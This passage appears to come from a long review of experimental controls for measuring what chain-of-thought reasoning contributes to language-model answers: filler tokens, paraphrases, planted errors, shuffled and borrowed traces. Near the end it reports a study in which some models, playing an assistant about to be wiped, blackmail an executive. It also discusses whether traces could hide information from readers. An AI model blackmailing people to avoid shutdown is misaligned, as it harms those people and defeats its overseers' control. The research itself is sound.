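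Lanham and colleagues tested longer filler. They replaced each trace with repeated filler tokens, each a space and three dots, and varied the number in steps of five from zero up to the length of the longest of the 100 traces for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tasks. It fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA as the filler got longer, which they suggested may be because the model had not seen such sequences in training.

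Goyal and colleagues tested whether training would help by giving models a special "pause" token. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary web text, with pauses inserted at random to make up about 10% of each sequence. The models had to predict only the real words, not the pauses. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, adding 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer.

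With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the larger model beat a normally trained one on eight of the nine tasks. It scored 18 percentage points higher on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, and 8 points higher on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K it scored only 8.5%, compared with 7.5% for the normally trained model. Pauses in fine-tuning alone gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered the score on GSM8K. When the researchers used pauses only in pretraining, just two tasks clearly improved, so most of the benefit came from computing over the pauses when answering. Adding 10 or 50 full stops to a normally trained model's prompt had no benefit.

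The pause-trained models also did worse than normal ones when the researchers removed the pauses completely. Removing the filler is a distribution shift for a model trained with it.

Even with training, models don't easily learn to use filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters on 10 million 3SUM problems. On lists of 12 inputs, it scored 100% with dots, while a model trained five times as long without dots scored 66%, close to guessing. On a simpler task, counting matching pairs in disguised inputs, the scores were 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without it, and 95.1% with a written chain.

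But these models had trained on an equal mix of dots and written chains that listed the sum of every pair. The chains in effect showed the model which sum each dot could compute. Three models trained only on dots, with lists of 14 inputs, stayed at about 71%. When the written chains were serial, with later steps depending on earlier ones, eight of nine models did not benefit from dots. Since most human reasoning is serial, ordinary training text seemed unlikely to teach a model to use filler.

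### Filler helps recent models

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that several recent models had learned to use filler tokens. His main test set had 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 came from an American middle-school contest, and most of the others came from Hungarian high-school contests that are little known elsewhere. He avoided better-known collections because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of their problems without reasoning, whatever their difficulty, which suggests it had memorised answers.

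Each prompt began with ten solved examples. Before the new problem, it included an instruction to give only a number and a note that filler would follow the problem, to provide "extra space to process the problem before answering". The filler, such as a count from 1 to 300, came after the problem in the user's message. Putting it there instead of in the model's reasoning block probably made it less strange. Greenblatt prefilled the reply with "Answer:" for Anthropic's models and put the word at the end of the user's message for the others.

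Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems without filler and 51.0% with the count to 300. This gain is very unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷ in a paired test). Three hundred words of "lorem ipsum", a dummy Latin text, also gave 51%, and a row of dots gave 50%. Stating the problem five times with no filler gave 51.2%. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 7 points from the count, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no measurable gain. Claude Opus 3, released in 2024, was the earliest model to benefit from repetition, so nobody noticed the ability for well over a year.

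Repetition usually worked at least as well as filler, and better in weaker models. Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points from five copies of the problem but only 1.1 from the count, and the smaller gain could be chance. But repetition adds relevant content, so it is not really filler. When a transformer processes the first copy of a problem, it can use only the text up to that point, but when it processes the second, it can use the whole problem.

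Greenblatt cautions that filler may help only with arithmetic, and that arithmetic may limit the model even on problems that people find hard for other reasons. His problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and filler helped even more on a set of pure arithmetic expressions, where Opus 4.5's score rose from 46.8% to 58.7% when the filler was a count to 100.

### A test of expectation

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested another explanation. The note about extra space to think might simply have told the model that the situation called for a correct answer. This is the same worry as with a patient who improves because the doctor has said that the pill works. Greenblatt tested it by changing the note and the filler separately:

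| | Note about extra space | No note |
|---|---|---|
| Filler present | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| Filler absent | 45.8% | 45.2% |

These are the four cells of the balanced placebo design. The filler adds 5.3 points with the note and 5.2 without it, and the note adds 0.7 points with filler and 0.6 without. The two effects are almost exactly additive, and nearly all of the gain comes from the filler. When Greenblatt kept the filler but called it "distractor tokens", the score was again 51.1%. If the model had improved because the prompt described the filler as helpful, calling it a distractor should have reduced the gain.

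(The cell with a note but no filler required a false statement, and another commenter objected to lying to models. He proposed telling the model truthfully that there was a certain chance of filler, then comparing the cases with and without it.)

This test rules out the description as the cause, but the filler itself could still work as a cue. Placing the filler before the question helps check for this. A transformer attends only to earlier text, so filler before a question cannot hold any computation about that question, although it makes the prompt just as long and about as odd. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried both positions with Opus 4.5 on multiplication of four-digit numbers. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, but repeating it before the question gave only 73.4%.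 On arithmetic expressions, accuracy was 45.8% without filler, 52.5% with filler after the question and 44.2% with filler before it.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internal computation of open models. In DeepSeek V3, filler raised accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The answer position attended less to the question and more to the filler, which itself attended to the question. The researchers could read intermediate results from the model's internal state at the filler positions. On a task such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death, they copied the cached computations for 100 dots from one problem into another with a different fact. The answer to the first problem rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore held problem-specific information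 that the model used in its answer.

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. On this task at least, filler looked more like an ordinary single pass with more token positions than like a hidden version of written reasoning.

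A gain from filler alone does not prove hidden reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, including the question. On multiplication without worked examples, the model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with a count as filler, and 60.7% with the count blocked. The model could not have used the blocked positions to work on the question. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or the distance between the question and the answer.

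### What each difference estimates

Since filler can now help a model, subtracting the filler score from the full score no longer gives the same result as subtracting the score for a direct answer. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, which gives three differences:

| Difference | Points | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning minus direct answer | 45.4 | The gain from reasoning over this way of answering directly |
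| Own reasoning minus filler | 39.6 | The value of the content beyond what the model gets from filler |
| Filler minus direct answer | 5.8 | The benefit of filler, less any harm from its strangeness |

The first difference is the sum of the other two. Someone deciding whether to pay for reasoning wants the first, because users don't normally add filler. The second is closer to the effect of the reasoning's content, though it still includes the effects of the answer line and any cues in the trace. If the goal is to estimate the best accuracy the model can reach without written reasoning, filler is another way of prompting it rather than a control, and the lower bound rises from 45.2% to 51.0%.

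The second difference can also mislead anyone comparing generations of models. Suppose two models both score 40% when answering directly and 90% with reasoning, but filler leaves the older one at 40% and raises the newer one to 52%. The advantage of reasoning over filler falls from 50 points to 38 because filler itself helps the newer model, although users of both models still gain 50 points from reasoning.

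These gains don't conflict with the finding that filler recovers none of the benefit of verbose traces, because that finding compares filler with longer written reasoning, not with an immediate answer. Even for Opus 4.5, filler recovered only about an eighth of what reasoning added.

### Why a null result is ambiguous

If filler tokens don't change accuracy, the model may be unable to use the extra positions, or it may gain from them but lose as much from the strange input. Lanham and colleagues concluded that their model did not use the extra computation, and later results from weak models support them. But they attributed two small drops in accuracy to the unfamiliar text, and the same effect could have hidden small gains on the other tasks.

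With Gemini 3 Pro, the choice of filler determined whether accuracy rose or fell on Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions. A count to 100 lowered it from 53.2% to 31.8%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. On the competition problems, a count to 300 raised accuracy from 46.1% to 53.3%. The model can therefore benefit from additional positions on both kinds of problem, but someone who had tried only the count on arithmetic would have concluded that it can't.

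Filler is less unfamiliar to a model when the prompt includes worked examples that contain it. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, fruits and names of American states. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy without examples. After two examples with the same filler, all 17 raised accuracy, by an average of 3 points. This suggests that much of the earlier harm came from unfamiliarity.

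A task that is too hard or too easy can also produce a null result. Given ten examples, Qwen3-235B solved only 11% of the arithmetic expressions, and no filler helped. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%, which left almost no room for improvement. A fair test needs problems that the model sometimes gets right without reasoning.

Apparent gains need checking too. The largest in the study by Baherwani and colleagues was for Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. This model does not allow prefilling, so the researchers told it to write the count itself, and it reasoned in words in about 90% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, so the remaining problems were probably easier. Under the same instruction, Opus 4.5 reasoned in about 60% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. When a prefill almost eliminated the reasoning, it scored 57% to 58%.

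### Choosing the type, position and amount

No type of filler is best for every model. Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on the competition problems with dots, counting or lorem ipsum. DeepSeek V3 did worse with scrambled counts and alphabets than with ordered ones, by about 10 points on the fact-and-number task. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the types of filler that did the most harm when the prompt had no examples gave the best results when it had five or ten.

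Qwen3.5-397B was the most extreme case. Given ten examples, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler and 92.1% with Fibonacci numbers as filler, but almost none with animals, fruits or colours. With those fillers, it wrote very long outputs instead of short answers. A drop like this doesn't measure the value of reasoning, and an experimenter can detect it by counting the replies in the required format.

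Filler should come after the question and before the word "Answer:". Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) found in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* that accuracy on mathematics dropped sharply when the filler came after "Answer:", probably because a model tends to predict another space after a row of spaces.

The right amount varies as well. Goyal and colleagues found that 10 pauses were best for GSM8K and that 50 took accuracy back to the baseline, whereas 10 were too few for SQuAD. These are some of Greenblatt's results for counts of different lengths:

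| Model and task | None | To 30 | To 100 | To 300 | To 1,000 | To 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition | 45.2% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| Sonnet 4, competition | 30.2% | 33.7% | 35.6% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 32.6% |
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 15.8% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 11.0% | – |

Most of the gain comes from the first 30 numbers. Very long counts help less, and they can leave a weaker model below its score without filler. Jang and colleagues found a much steeper decline when they tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using spaces, dashes, full stops and other single characters as filler. Beyond 1,024 added tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, about the same as guessing among four options. They suggest that long runs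 of one character are too rare in training text for models to handle.

The smallest model Jang and colleagues tested, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained the most from filler, up to 12.4 points. They attribute this to the extra room for computation, but in the studies by Goyal and Greenblatt the larger or stronger models gained more. Because Jang and colleagues scored only the relative probabilities of the option letters, filler might instead have corrected a small model's bias towards one letter.

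The decline at large amounts of filler undermines the original purpose of the control. Filler is supposed to match the length of the reasoning, which was easy when a trace had four sentences. But a current model may write 12,000 tokens on a hard problem, and that many dots could harm performance far more than removing the reasoning does. For long traces, a researcher probably can't match the length and also keep the filler harmless. Testing several amounts of filler, up to the full length if possible, at least shows where the harm begins.

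## Changing the reasoning: paraphrases, planted errors and borrowed traces

Filler can match a trace in length, but a long row of dots looks nothing like reasoning and may lower accuracy by itself. Reasoning text makes a more natural replacement. Researchers can edit the model's own trace or borrow one from another problem, and the resulting controls differ in how much of the original they keep:

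| Control | What it keeps | What it changes | Nearest target quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Meaning and order | Wording | Effect of exact wording |
| Planted error | Form, and most of the facts | One fact or a few | Dependence of an answer on a step |
| Shuffled text | Words | Order | Effect of content, for the part that lies in the order |
| Borrowed trace | Style and length | All relevance to the problem | Effect of content |

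Planted errors and borrowed traces carry a risk that dots don't. They can contain a wrong conclusion, which the model may adopt.

### Paraphrases

Lanham and colleagues used paraphrases to test whether a trace might carry information in its phrasing, such as word choice or punctuation, that a human reader would miss. They thought training could encourage this because it rewards correct answers but may also favour short replies or discourage some kinds of reasoning. A second language model reworded the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on. It was not given the question, so it could not use it to steer the text towards the right option. The main model completed the trace from each reworded opening and then answered as usual.

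They had good reason not to paraphrase complete traces, because an accurate paraphrase would include the answer line, and the model could copy the answer from there regardless of any changes to the rest.

Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched ordinary accuracy on almost every task, however much of the trace was reworded. This is evidence against a code in the phrasing, but mostly on AQuA, where reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points. Reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 points on every other task, so a paraphrase could have destroyed the whole benefit there without changing the score much. The main model also wrote the rest of each trace in its own words, so it could have restored whatever the paraphrase had removed. Some codes also survive a paraphrase. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number before writing it down, which hides the information in the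 numbers, and a good paraphrase keeps those.

Paraphrasing can't show how much the reasoning contributes. A paraphrase keeps the facts, the calculation and the conclusion, so accuracy should hold steady whether the model depends on every step or doesn't use the trace at all.

If accuracy changes, the paraphraser may have altered more than the wording. It can drop a step, as in an example from Lanham and colleagues. The original trace concludes that the only similarity between light and sound is that both are waves, then names option (C). The paraphrase omits both the word "only" and the letter. A paraphraser can also add a missing step or correct an arithmetic error. Hiding the question from the paraphraser makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because traces often restate the question. These changes would raise accuracy and could offset a drop caused by the loss of hidden information.

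Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, checked for such changes. They had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reword traces from four larger Qwen3 models with instructions to keep every name and number, and they discarded any paraphrase that didn't. For the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, 61% to 85% of paraphrases passed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, only 12% passed on one set of questions and 7% on another. Paraphrases that passed turned about 1% to 5% of correct answers into wrong ones. This is a useful estimate of the damage from rewording alone, but the traces whose paraphrases passed may be the easiest to reword. A paraphrase is also off-policy text, so even a perfect one could slightly reduce accuracy.

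### Planted errors

An experimenter who plants an error changes a fact in the trace and checks whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues gave one sentence of each trace to a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant, and prompted it to write a mistaken version. They replaced the original sentence with the mistaken one, removed everything after it and let the main model write the rest. In the television problem, the mistake changed the share of television owners with at least four sets from 24% to 20%. The main model then calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, which was not an option, and settled on 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the trace.

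With planted mistakes, the area over the curve ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA, and it was higher than for truncation on all eight tasks. One likely reason is that a mistake adds false information, while truncation only removes information. But the main model also sampled a new ending each time, which can change the answer even without a planted mistake. A better baseline would be a new ending sampled from the same point with the correct sentence in place.

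Unchanged answers are also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored its trace or followed it closely enough to correct the mistake. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of the planted mistakes plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been real mistakes and may have changed nothing important.

Other researchers keep the original later steps instead of letting the model rewrite them. This removes the variation between endings but usually leaves the correct answer at the end of the trace.

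### The answer line

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia split the worked solutions that come with GSM8K problems into thirds and corrupted every step in one third by swapping arithmetic operations and adding one to the numbers. He then gave the model the question and the altered solution and asked for the answer. GSM8K solutions normally end with a line such as "The answer is 24".

For Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points on 300 problems. When Garcia removed the answer line from the same solutions, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The middle third was then the most sensitive, with a drop of 6 points. In a smaller set of 100 problems with the answer line in place, corrupting the first or middle third had not lowered accuracy at all. The model was mostly using the answer line, so the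 standard test alone would have led a researcher to greatly overestimate the contribution of the last few steps.

The pattern reversed on 60 artificial problems whose solutions define their quantities early and never restate the answer. Corrupting the first third lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%.

Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately:

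| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Garcia stresses that a correct answer line almost completely makes up for corrupted steps. But the steps matter much more when the answer line is wrong. Correct steps then add 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger, compared with 5 and 1.3 when the answer line is correct. So the models can use the steps, but an experiment that corrupts only the steps and leaves the answer line correct would miss this.

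In the third row of the table, the steps are correct but the last line contradicts them. Garcia ran this conflicting-answer test on more models and counted how often they gave the planted wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Gave the planted answer | Accuracy, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
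| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% | 30% |

Inability to finish the calculation does not fully explain why the smaller models gave the planted answer. In another test, with 200 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% from the steps with no answer line, but gave the planted answer 87% of the time when a wrong answer line followed the same kind of steps.

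The effect almost disappears at 32 billion parameters. The tests of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models used a more forceful wrong line than those of Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5-32B, so size isn't the only difference between the rows. But the trend holds with the milder line, which Qwen 2.5 models followed 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The confound is therefore worst in small open models, which many of these studies use because they are cheap to experiment on.

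When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer 2% of the time instead of 59%, so the effect depends on the wrong answer coming at the end. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong line at the end of its own traces 69% of the time, about as often as at the end of the supplied solutions, so off-policy text doesn't explain the result.

Removing the answer line can itself disrupt a model's answers. In one version, Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers and scored 6%. A more neutral sentence raised accuracy to 27%, still far below the 61% the model scored with the original line. With the neutral sentence in place, corrupting the last third raised accuracy to 39%, apparently because the corruption disrupted that sentence as well. Missing reasoning can't explain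 this improvement, so some of the effect must be $S$. On the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats, the corruption lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 without it. The model could solve all of these without the line, so the contrast may be smaller on the rest.

Garcia recommends three prerequisites for any study of this kind. Researchers should confirm that the model does significantly better with the chain of thought than with the question alone, because otherwise it may be bypassing the chain. They should report where in the chain the answer appears. They should also corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, since a test of one position can't distinguish a useful step from a stated answer. If the chains end with an answer line, all the corruption tests need to be repeated without it.

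### Shuffled text

Shuffling keeps every word of a trace and changes only the order. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a trace, altered it, and gave it to the same model or another one to answer from. They used eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. These are the results for one pairing on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and difficult mathematics (MATH-Hard):

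| Text before the answer | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original trace | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Changing the order of the sentences cost less than two points on either task. To measure how much order within a sentence matters, Wang and Wei calculated how far blocks of $n$ words close the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences:

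$$\text{GR}(n) = \frac{A_n - A_{\text{words}}}{A_{\text{sentences}} - A_{\text{words}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. For blocks of three words, this gives 0.63 on MMLU-Pro and 0.60 on MATH-Hard. A few other pairings needed blocks of five words to close half of the gap in mathematics, perhaps because a useful piece of an equation is longer than a useful phrase.

These results are compatible with a need for serial computation, because the trace was shuffled only after a model had written the steps in order, with each step available to the next. Once a trace contains an intermediate result, a later forward pass can use it wherever it appears. Shuffling therefore tests how a model uses a finished trace and can't show whether the model that wrote it had to produce the steps in order.

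Wang and Wei ruled out two simpler explanations. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the words of a trace help because of the information they contain about the problem, not just because they share its topic. When they shuffled the question instead of the trace, the model needed much longer blocks to recover, so models aren't simply good at unscrambling text.

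Larger reasoning models tolerate even more disorder. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a trace does little harm to accuracy. With every word of the trace in random order, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 89.7% of AIME 2025 problems and OLMo-3.1-32B solved 77.7%, compared with about 78% for OLMo with the original trace. A model probably could not follow an argument in that state. AIME answers are whole numbers, and a long trace may repeat its final answer many times, so the model might pick out the number that occurs most often, or the one whose neighboring words most suggest an answer, without using the reasoning.

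The unit of the shuffle greatly affects what is removed. Ballon and colleagues shuffled individual tokens, which breaks up words and long numbers, and the shuffled reasoning kept only a small part of the benefit. Two studies that both report "shuffled reasoning" may therefore have removed very different things.

### Copying the last number

For short arithmetic problems and small models, copying explains most of the tolerance for disorder. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K. He placed an altered trace at the start of the model's turn, added the marker that normally comes before a GSM8K answer, and let the model complete it. These results for two of the models include only problems that they had originally solved:

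| Trace | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99.6% |
| Other numbers wrong, final answer correct | 100% | 99.1% |
| Steps correct, final answer wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Steps correct, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% |
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% |

Corrupting every intermediate number made no difference as long as the correct answer was left intact. The fourth row shows that the models can nevertheless use the steps, at least sometimes. Qwen solved 40% of the problems from the steps alone, compared with 11% from the question. When the same steps ended in a wrong number, Qwen almost always copied it, and its accuracy fell below its accuracy with no trace. Most of the problems that the models could finish from the steps had only one operation left.

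This is also why shuffling the steps does so little harm here. A random shuffle moves the answer away from the end, and accuracy falls somewhat. When Liu kept the answer last and shuffled only the other steps, this recovered 99% of the lost accuracy for Qwen and 93% for Llama.

Whether the models copied a wrong number depended on its wording as well as its position. When the number came last, they copied it 88% to 89% of the time if the text presented it as the answer, 26% to 45% if it stood alone, and 21% to 34% if it followed the word "Note".

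Liu also found that, without any intervention, the models' answers matched the last number in their traces in 96% to 97% of cases, and in over 90% of cases where the answer was wrong. He takes this as a sign of copying, but the planted numbers are much better evidence, because a model that miscalculates, writes down the wrong result and then reports it would produce the same match.

The shortcut worked less well on logic puzzles with lettered answers, where Qwen and Llama kept only 44% and 21% of their advantage over guessing after a shuffle. On GSM8K, all three models had kept at least 68% of the benefit. Larger models were also less likely to copy an added wrong number, and Qwen2.5-7B did so only 9.5% of the time. Garcia found a rate of 59% to 100% for the same model, but the two studies planted the error differently. Garcia replaced the answer line, while Liu added the wrong number after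 a correct answer that remained in the trace. A model of this size may prefer the correct answer when the trace contains both.

Wang and Wei likewise found little sign of copying in newer models. Removing every sentence that declared an answer did not significantly change accuracy on MMLU-Pro or a set of medical questions, and lowered it by about half a point on LogiQA. Cutting progressively more text from the end of the trace lowered accuracy gradually, with no sudden fall where the conclusion disappeared. But these tests only removed answers. Garcia's 3-billion-parameter model also did well without an answer line, yet still followed a wrong one. To test whether a model follows the answer line over the steps, the line has to contradict the steps, because removing it only shows whether the model needs it.

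### Borrowed traces as active placebos

A borrowed trace is the closest thing to an active placebo in this kind of experiment. It has the length, tone, vocabulary and apparent self-checking of real reasoning, and if the same model wrote it, it also resembles the model's usual text. It lacks only relevance to the problem, which is what the experiment tests. But a good active placebo must also not affect the illness. If a pill meant only to dry the mouth also made depression worse, the real drug would look more effective than it is.

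Li, Shi and Li show how large that error can be. They used questions that require combining facts from several passages, taken from two collections, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The model wrote a trace from the passages, the researchers replaced it, and the model then gave a short answer with the passages still available. These are the shares of answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B that exactly matched the correct one, over 2,000 questions from each collection:

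| Text in place of the trace | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Its last line only | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Own trace without its last line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| Summary of the relevant passages, same length | 47.5% | 51.6% | 32.6% | 38.1% |
| Short placeholder | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
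| Nothing | 37.9% | 43.3% | 16.1% | 24.5% |
| Trace from another question, same length | 7.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The smaller model's score on HotpotQA fell by 6.2 points when its trace was replaced with the placeholder, which only marked the reasoning as masked, and by 40.8 points when it was replaced with the borrowed trace. Both controls remove the whole original trace, so missing reasoning can't explain the 34.6-point difference. Unless the placeholder somehow helped the model, at least 34.6 points of the larger drop are $S$.

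The two models scored 13.3% and 16.1% on HotpotQA with no passages and no trace, and they did worse with all the passages and a borrowed trace. Losing the reasoning can't make a model with the passages do worse than one without them, so the borrowed trace must have misled the models. In the terms Li and Janson used for parts of a network, most of this damage is spoofing rather than deletion.

The last line of the borrowed trace is probably responsible. Keeping only the last line of the models' own traces preserved nearly all of the benefit. When Li, Shi and Li replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage, 40% to 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the passages were still available. Deleting the most useful step made only 5% to 16% of them wrong. A borrowed trace ends with a confident answer to another question, and the model has only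 a few tokens to reply.

The researchers built the summary from passage sentences that the datasets' annotations mark as relevant. Nobody could produce it without those annotations, but it worked about as well as the model's trace on HotpotQA and slightly better on MuSiQue. For these questions, the trace seems to have helped mainly by picking out the relevant facts, and other text of the same length that does so can replace it.

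### Borrowing from a nearly identical problem

The same study's main experiment uses a more carefully chosen borrowed trace. Li, Shi and Li edited the passages to change the answer, for example by giving a person a different birthplace, and had the model write one trace from the original version and one from the edited version. They then paired each trace with the other version of the passages, so that it fit the question in every respect except the crucial fact. The model has used the current evidence if its answer agrees with the passages, and outdated reasoning if its answer agrees with the trace.

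They ran the test in two ways. In one, they put the trace in the model's own reasoning block after the passages and let the model continue. In the other, they made a new request with reasoning switched off and supplied the trace as part of the user's message, followed by the passages. These are the results on HotpotQA:

| Model | Gain from a matching trace, reasoning block | Gain from a matching trace, new request | Followed the passages in a conflict, reasoning block | Followed the passages in a conflict, new request |
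|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 points | 8.3 points | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 points | 3.7 points | 14.1% | 60.1% |

A matching trace helped by similar amounts in both settings, but a conflicting trace misled the models far more often when it was placed inside the reasoning block. An experiment that only removed the trace would have found little difference between the two settings. How much a matching trace helps a model therefore does not reliably predict how much a conflicting one will mislead it.

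Much of the gap comes from the order of the text. Putting the passages before the trace in the new request closed most of the gap for Gemma and Qwen, but not for gpt-oss-20b. Labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning did not make the model rely on it more. Telling Qwen3-14B, in the reasoning block, to check the trace against the passages did not help. It followed the outdated trace in 73.6% of conflicts with this instruction and 72.2% without it. When it could reason again from the current passages, it followed the outdated trace in 4.4% of conflicts.

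These results suggest some precautions when using a borrowed trace as a control. Cutting the trace's conclusion removes the most obvious source of false answers, although intermediate numbers or names can still mislead. Placing the trace before the question or evidence, instead of directly before the answer, should weaken its influence further. Counting how often the model gives the borrowed trace's answer provides a rough lower limit on the damage from misleading content. Even then, a borrowed trace is best used alongside a placeholder or direct-answer control, because on its own it can make the content of reasoning look several times more valuable than it is.

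A borrowed trace can also understate what the reasoning contributes. A trace from a similar problem may contain a formula or method that the model can reuse, so the control restores part of what it was meant to remove. Ballon and colleagues found both positive and negative effects. A trace from a distant subject avoids this accidental help but looks more out of place.

### Models that grew up with borrowed traces

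*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* takes away most of the strangeness by making borrowed traces part of the training. The study used small models, with 124 million parameters, and artificial word problems whose traces a program can check step by step. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22. The models trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations, and each set of models saw a different kind of trace:

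| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Borrowed from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on borrowed traces still solved most familiar problems, but the models that wrote no trace did better, at 87.6%. Most of these problems were easy enough to solve directly, and the borrowed traces slightly reduced accuracy, so the result doesn't show that writing something that looks like reasoning is useful. Choosing borrowed traces with the right number of operations made no real difference (81.4%).

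The models trained on borrowed traces did much worse as the problems got harder. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

Irrelevant traces appeared throughout these models' training, so unfamiliar text can explain little of their failure. The gap between correct and borrowed traces therefore gives a cleaner estimate of how much the content contributes than it would in an ordinary model. The gap is 18 points across all familiar problems and 79 points on those with fifteen operations, so anyone who reports a single figure for the content's contribution has to state how hard the problems were.

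The scrambled traces fall in between. The tokens in the first part of each trace were in random order and the remaining sentences were intact, so no trace passed the program's check. Yet models with these traces solved 75% of problems with fifteen operations, three times as many as models without a trace. The names and values were still in the text, and the models could use them in the readable steps at the end.

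## Controls the model could have produced itself: resampling and retraining

Training small models on borrowed traces made the traces familiar to them. Experimenters can get a similar advantage with other models by comparing only texts that the model wrote itself, or by training the model until the control becomes familiar. Both methods reduce the effect of strangeness, $S$, by making the control less strange to the model, but each has its own problems.

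### Regenerating from a chosen sentence

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is a poor basis for conclusions about a model's reasoning, because the model could have written many others. Their main test puts the model in the role of an AI assistant that a company is about to wipe. The assistant's inbox shows that the executive responsible is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, then did the following for each sentence:

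1. Delete the sentence and everything after it.
2. Let the model continue from that point 100 times.
3. Keep the continuations whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the deleted one, according to a program that scores the similarity of sentences.
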